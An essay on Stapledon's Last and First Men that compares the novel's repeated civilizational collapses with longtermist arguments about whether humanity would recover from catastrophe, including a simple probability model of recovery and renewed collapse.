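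The colony still failed. Something in the water destroyed people's digestion, and they could not adapt to the heat. A cancer attacked their nerves, and as education declined, unskilled workers caused a series of subatomic accidents. The survivors concluded that all tampering with nature was wicked, and out of fear they burned the books and instruments, unlike the Siberians, who had kept a library they could not read.

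When the sun's collision with a gas cloud threatened Venus, the Eighth Men could not live on Neptune themselves, so they designed the Ninth Men to settle it. The new species was a small, delicate copy of their own type and needed a civilized environment, which Neptune's earthquakes and heavy, violent atmosphere soon destroyed. The narrator says the Eighth Men should have designed a tough, fertile brute and left evolution to produce something more human later. By luck, the colonists' descendants became such brutes anyway, evolving into grazers, hunters and burrowers. After about three hundred million years, a rabbit-like creature began to develop hands.

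Knowing that the sun will kill them, the Last Men try to scatter microscopic seeds among the stars, each with a tendency to evolve towards intelligence. In the epilogue, set twenty thousand years after the rest of the narrator's message, civilization is collapsing again, this time just before extinction. Radiation has damaged the Last Men's brains, and the most unselfish society in the book has become cruel and suspicious. Hunger and revolution have broken out in the Antarctic. Of several hundred stations built to launch the seeds, fewer than twenty have ever worked.

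### Is the history a cycle?

The narrator often writes as though history repeats itself. He compares it to a symphony whose themes return in new keys, and Stapledon titles one section on Neptune "Da Capo", the musical instruction to repeat from the beginning. The Last Men also believe that time is circular, so that long after the stars have died, events will lead back to the Beginning of the universe. But the narrator calls time "cyclic" and "not repetitive". Events will return to the very same Beginning, which cannot happen twice because there is no other time in which to count a repetition. Under this theory, nobody gets a second attempt at history, and it has no bearing on whether a fallen civilization will return.

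The narrator also calls the culture of the Fifth Men, whose civilization never fell, "in a manner spiral". Every hundred thousand years or so they left one set of interests for another, and when they came back to the old ones they found far more in them.

Collapse recurs throughout the book, but not in a true cycle, where each stage would help to bring on the next. The Fourteenth Men come closest, because for three hundred million years they repeatedly climb to a world civilization and then wreck it through faults they cannot outgrow. Most other falls have no such pattern. Martians, the moon, a gas cloud and a sick star end civilizations at very different stages, and the gaps between falls range from a few thousand years to hundreds of millions, so a reader could not use one fall to predict the next.

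The narrator describes the last four hundred million years as almost steady progress, stopped only by the accident to the sun. There are setbacks, but they never again reduce people to animals. De Abaitua says the novel "is not progressive", which is fair only for about the first 1,600 million years.

Readers in 1930 could compare the book with a well-known cyclical theory of history, that of the German writer Oswald Spengler, whose *The Decline of the West* had begun to appear in English in 1926. The National Interest's *The Great Doomsayer* describes Spengler's subject as a succession of meaningless, unconnected rises and falls, and points out that cyclical theories of history are ancient. A reviewer in The Spectator (1929) compared reading Spengler to climbing a high tower from which all the kingdoms of history become visible and make sense, and warned that an impressionable reader could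 lose his head. Stapledon offers a similarly broad view of history, but his preface doesn't mention Spengler, and the similarity is poor evidence of influence.

In Stapledon's novel, fallen civilizations can affect others millions of years later. The dust of the dead Martians first causes a lung disease, but during the Third Dark Age some animals adapt to it and come to depend on it. The Great Brains build it into their own cells to communicate at a distance, then pass this ability on to the Fifth Men as telepathy. On Venus the dust grows out of control and becomes a nerve cancer that helps to ruin the colony.

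Spengler and Stapledon also differ about fate. In a passage the Spectator reviewer quotes, Spengler writes that destiny has set our civilization's direction "within narrow limits". Stapledon's narrator says that our species might have avoided its dark age with slightly better luck or a little more self-control in the century after the First World War.

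## Would humanity recover? The longtermist arguments

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters point out that humanity could last for millions of years, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. On this view, how much a collapse matters depends on what happens after it.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and argued that the deaths of the last one per cent would matter far more than the deaths of the first 99. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing such disasters, repeats the comparison, assuming that recovery from the smaller war takes centuries. Losing a few centuries would matter little compared with losing millions of years. But if the survivors never rebuilt, the smaller war would also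 destroy most of humanity's future.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney define an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or another irreversible outcome that is similarly bad. A collapse therefore qualifies only if it is permanent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment as well as civilization, leaving people as foragers forever.

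Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, distinguishes two kinds of permanent failure through collapse in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): unrecovered collapse and recurrent collapse, in which civilization repeatedly recovers and falls again. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he doubted that the recurrent pattern could last, because something would have to bring civilization down every time without ever destroying it permanently. He expected the pattern to end eventually in extinction or in something more stable. Stapledon's Fourteenth Men repeat the cycle for three hundred million years, but only because he gives them faults they cannot outgrow.

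For a long time most thinkers took recovery for granted. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes Aristotle's guess that people had developed and lost every art and science infinitely often. According to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), the astronomer Laplace accepted in 1796 that a comet would probably strike the Earth eventually but was confident that civilization would re-emerge. By about 1930, when Stapledon's novel appeared, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was warning that survivors of a collapse had no guarantee of getting civilization back.

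Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill are hopeful, though neither treats recovery as certain. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord observes that the Black Death did not end European civilization and that isolated peoples have founded civilizations several times. In notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from an extreme catastrophe at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 per cent if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone.

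A collapse is temporary only if enough people survive, have fuel and metal, and keep or rediscover what their ancestors knew. They must also want to rebuild and have enough children to do it, and what they build must last.

### Enough people survive

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that kill up to 99.99 per cent of people, which would leave about 800,000 survivors out of eight billion. She thought a collapse was very unlikely to lead directly to their extinction. The survivors would form many separate groups, and nearly all of them could fail without ending the species. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking refuges in advance, from which perhaps a hundred people could start again by hunting and gathering.

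Having survivors in separate groups gives less protection against extinction when the same thing threatens all of them. A long winter or a lingering disease could kill the survivors one settlement after another, and people who have always bought their food may not learn to grow it in time.

Stapledon's thirty-five survivors are fewer than Hanson's hundred, and the branch that stays human at one point shrinks to three people, so the species needs a lot of luck to survive. Far more people survive the fall of the World State, yet civilization still takes a hundred thousand years to return, so knowing that people will survive doesn't help us much in predicting how long recovery will take.

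### Fuel and metal suffice

Ord thinks that the remains of an earlier civilization would make rebuilding easier. The ruins would be full of refined metal, and he points out that re-forging old iron railings is much easier than smelting ore. He also expects abandoned mines to give survivors better access to coal than miners had in the eighteenth century.

MacAskill is more worried about coal. If people burn the deposits near the surface, a later society might have to industrialize without them, and he counts this as a reason to leave them in the ground. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilization, thinks such a society could make electricity with wind and water. Heat is the harder problem, because making iron, glass, bricks and cement takes a great deal of it. Charcoal can supply the heat, and Brazil still makes some of its iron that way, but growing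 the wood takes land that people may need for food. Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

The scrap in the ruins would also dwindle, because metal corrodes and some is lost whenever people melt it down. If each melting lost five per cent, half the stock would be gone after about fourteen rounds. Survivors who rebuilt within two centuries would have plenty of metal, but after several thousand years, or a second collapse, most of it would be scattered too thinly to collect.

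Stapledon's depleted planet is close to MacAskill's worst case, but the Patagonians still industrialize on it, as the optimists hope survivors could. They put up steel buildings, although they never master volcanic power. But Stapledon doesn't explain what heats their furnaces, so he leaves out the hardest step, which is the difficulty Dartnell identifies.

### Knowledge survives, or people find it again

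Survivors of a modern collapse would start with an enormous advantage over the first farmers. Books exist in millions of copies, and many people know that germs cause disease or that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces a current. Even a vague memory that something can be done saves generations of searching in the wrong places. Even without such knowledge, people invented farming independently several times.

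Modern science is different because it has arisen only once. Nobody knows whether it was bound to appear eventually or whether seventeenth-century Europe was lucky. Most texts on paper last centuries at best unless somebody copies them, and people who are short of food may not see the point of copying a physics textbook. Engineers can store data in quartz or DNA for immense periods, but they have done far less to make such records understandable to people who speak another language and have no machines.

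The Patagonians found the World State's printing plates before they had developed modern science, so we cannot tell whether they would ever have developed it by themselves. The Second Men did, long before they found the stone library, but Stapledon made them cleverer than we are. If science depends partly on luck, a people much like us would need the plates more than the Second Men would.

### People rebuild, and their numbers grow

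Whether a population recovers from a disaster, and how quickly, depends on its growth rate. Eighty million people, one per cent of eight billion, would return to eight billion in a little over nine centuries if their numbers grew by half a per cent a year. But in the farming millennia before 1700, the world's population grew by something like 0.04 per cent a year. At that rate the same recovery would take more than eleven thousand years, and if births only matched deaths, the population would never recover.

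Two chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* challenge the assumption that growth is automatic. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that the rapid growth of the past few centuries is no guide to the future, and that technological progress depends on population size because fewer people have fewer ideas and can support fewer specialists. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden reach a related conclusion from standard population models. If population growth depends only on the number of parents, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. The population catches up only if something else, such as a limited supply of land, would have slowed the larger population's growth.

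Modern birth rates may be a poor guide to birth rates after a collapse. People have small families today partly because of schooling, contraception and city life, and many of these would disappear. Farmers with plenty of empty land have often had large families. The link between population and ideas is harder to dismiss, because a few million scattered farmers would have little time for research even if their numbers were rising.

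Stapledon's Patagonians fit this picture fairly well. Their population grows slowly even after they industrialize, and their research is slow too. The people of the Third Dark Age are a stranger case, because they could rebuild but don't care to, and the population models all assume that survivors want to rebuild. Such indifference probably isn't a serious danger for us, since one energetic group would be enough to end the stagnation.

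### The new civilization does not fall again

A civilization that regained today's technology would also regain the power to destroy itself. Many longtermists hope this danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk stays high for a few centuries and then drops to a very low level, perhaps because people learn to control their weapons or settle other worlds.

The value of a recovery depends heavily on that drop. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of the future if every century is worth the same and the risk of extinction stays constant. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only about four times as much as one century, and at 0.1 per cent nearly a thousand times as much. The paper argues that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. If so, a recovery would usually add a few centuries of civilization, not the vast future that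 longtermists have in mind.

A rebuilt civilization might also need longer to reach safety than ours. With the best ores and fuels gone, every stage of development could take more time, and people would have to live with dangerous weapons throughout. Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.5 per cent a year and a civilization needs a hundred years to become safe. It would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving that long. If poorer resources extended the period to three hundred years, the chance would fall to 22 per cent, and a third civilization would have even fewer resources to draw on.

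Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, made a similar point in a 2019 article for BBC Future. He compared civilization to a badly made ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb. A fall from near the bottom does little harm, but a fall from high enough is fatal. People could go on farming after their farming kingdom collapsed, while few people in a modern city could feed themselves.

On the other hand, people who knew about one collapse might take more care to avoid another. The Patagonians knew about an earlier collapse but still revived subatomic power, believing that the warning applied only to others. Their civilization lasted fifteen thousand years from its earliest beginnings to the explosion, about a seventh as long as the dark age before it.

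### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how the chance of recovery and the chance of a second fall combine. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let p be the probability that a civilization reaches lasting safety before it collapses, and r the probability that people recover after a collapse. Humanity can reach safety at the first attempt, or it can fall, recover and face the same odds again. If P is the chance of ever reaching safety, then

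P = p + (1 − p) × r × P, which gives P = p / (1 − (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.2, each civilization is four times as likely to fall as to reach safety. Even so, P is about 71 per cent if r is 0.9, because humanity usually gets several attempts. If r is 0.5, P drops to 33 per cent.

The table compares these cases with two in which later civilizations do worse than the first. Its last column gives the share of humanity's chance of safety that a first collapse destroys, compared with 100% for extinction.

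| Assumptions | Chance of ever reaching safety | Chance left just after a first collapse | Share of the chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 every time, r = 0.9 | 71% | 64% | 10% |
| p = 0.2 every time, r = 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| p = 0.2 at first and 0.1 after any fall, r = 0.9 | 58% | 47% | 18% |
| p = 0.2 at first and halves after every fall, recovery certain | 35% | 19% | 47% |

When p never changes, the share lost is 1 − r, which is why longtermists who are confident of recovery worry much less about collapse than about extinction. But in the last row, people always recover, however often they fall, and the loss from a first collapse is still nearly half the loss from extinction, because each new civilization has worse odds than the one before. MacAskill's figure of 95 per cent is a value for r, so we can't work out from it alone how bad a collapse would be.

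The model allows any number of attempts, but the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable limits how many are possible. If the Earth stays habitable for another 600 million years, there is time for thousands of dark ages as long as Stapledon's First Dark Age, but for no more than twenty as long as his Third.

### Would another species count?

Whether the Second Men's civilization counts as humanity's recovery from the Patagonian disaster depends on what we wanted to save.

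Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it would cover the Second Men and might cover the clever monkeys of Africa. Ord speaks of humanity's potential, but he takes "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to, so the term covers the Second Men but probably not the monkeys.

If humans died out, we could not count on another intelligent species evolving to replace them. Some people once argued that chimpanzees or even octopuses would do so. Hear This Idea cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould against this view. He called *Homo sapiens* "an entity, not a tendency", meaning that our kind of mind was one unlikely result among many and that a rerun of evolution would probably not produce it. The anthropologist William W. Howells concluded that since a repeat was so unlikely, "we had better stay the hand that drops the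 bomb". Stapledon's story is easier to believe because it starts with surviving humans rather than another species, but intelligence still almost disappears in Siberia before it revives.

Ancestry seems the wrong test. The Great Brains descended from humans but ruled through slaves, while the Second Men were kinder than we are. If what matters is that the future contains good lives, the Second Men are a recovery, and ten million years is a tolerable delay. They are not a recovery if we care about our own projects, languages and families, which ended with the First Men. The Second Men could read the stone library, but they had no reason to continue its makers' work.

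### What writers on existential risk say about Stapledon

Moynihan's timeline of ideas about extinction includes Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), which it describes as a comparative study of how intelligent species destroy themselves, but not *Last and First Men*. Hear This Idea also recommends *Star Maker* and credits it with the first Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its light, although its own timeline credits the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with the first one, in 1895.

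Beard and Torres (2024) discuss *Last and First Men* in a few sentences of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies. They mistakenly call it *First and Last Men*, as H. G. Wells did in a letter to Stapledon, and count eight human species instead of eighteen. They single out the thirty-five survivors and observe that the human lineage continues although *Homo sapiens* does not.

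They also repeat Bostrom's warning about "good-story bias", the tendency to take exciting scenarios more seriously than dull ones. The warning applies to *Last and First Men*, since Stapledon admitted that he arranged humanity's downfall for aesthetic purposes.

Beard and Torres say that early reading of speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars of existential risk, but they mean the genre as a whole. De Abaitua traces Stapledon's influence on other fiction writers, including Jorge Luis Borges, who reviewed him and cited *Star Maker*. Longtermists ask many of the same questions as Stapledon, but that doesn't show that they got them from him.
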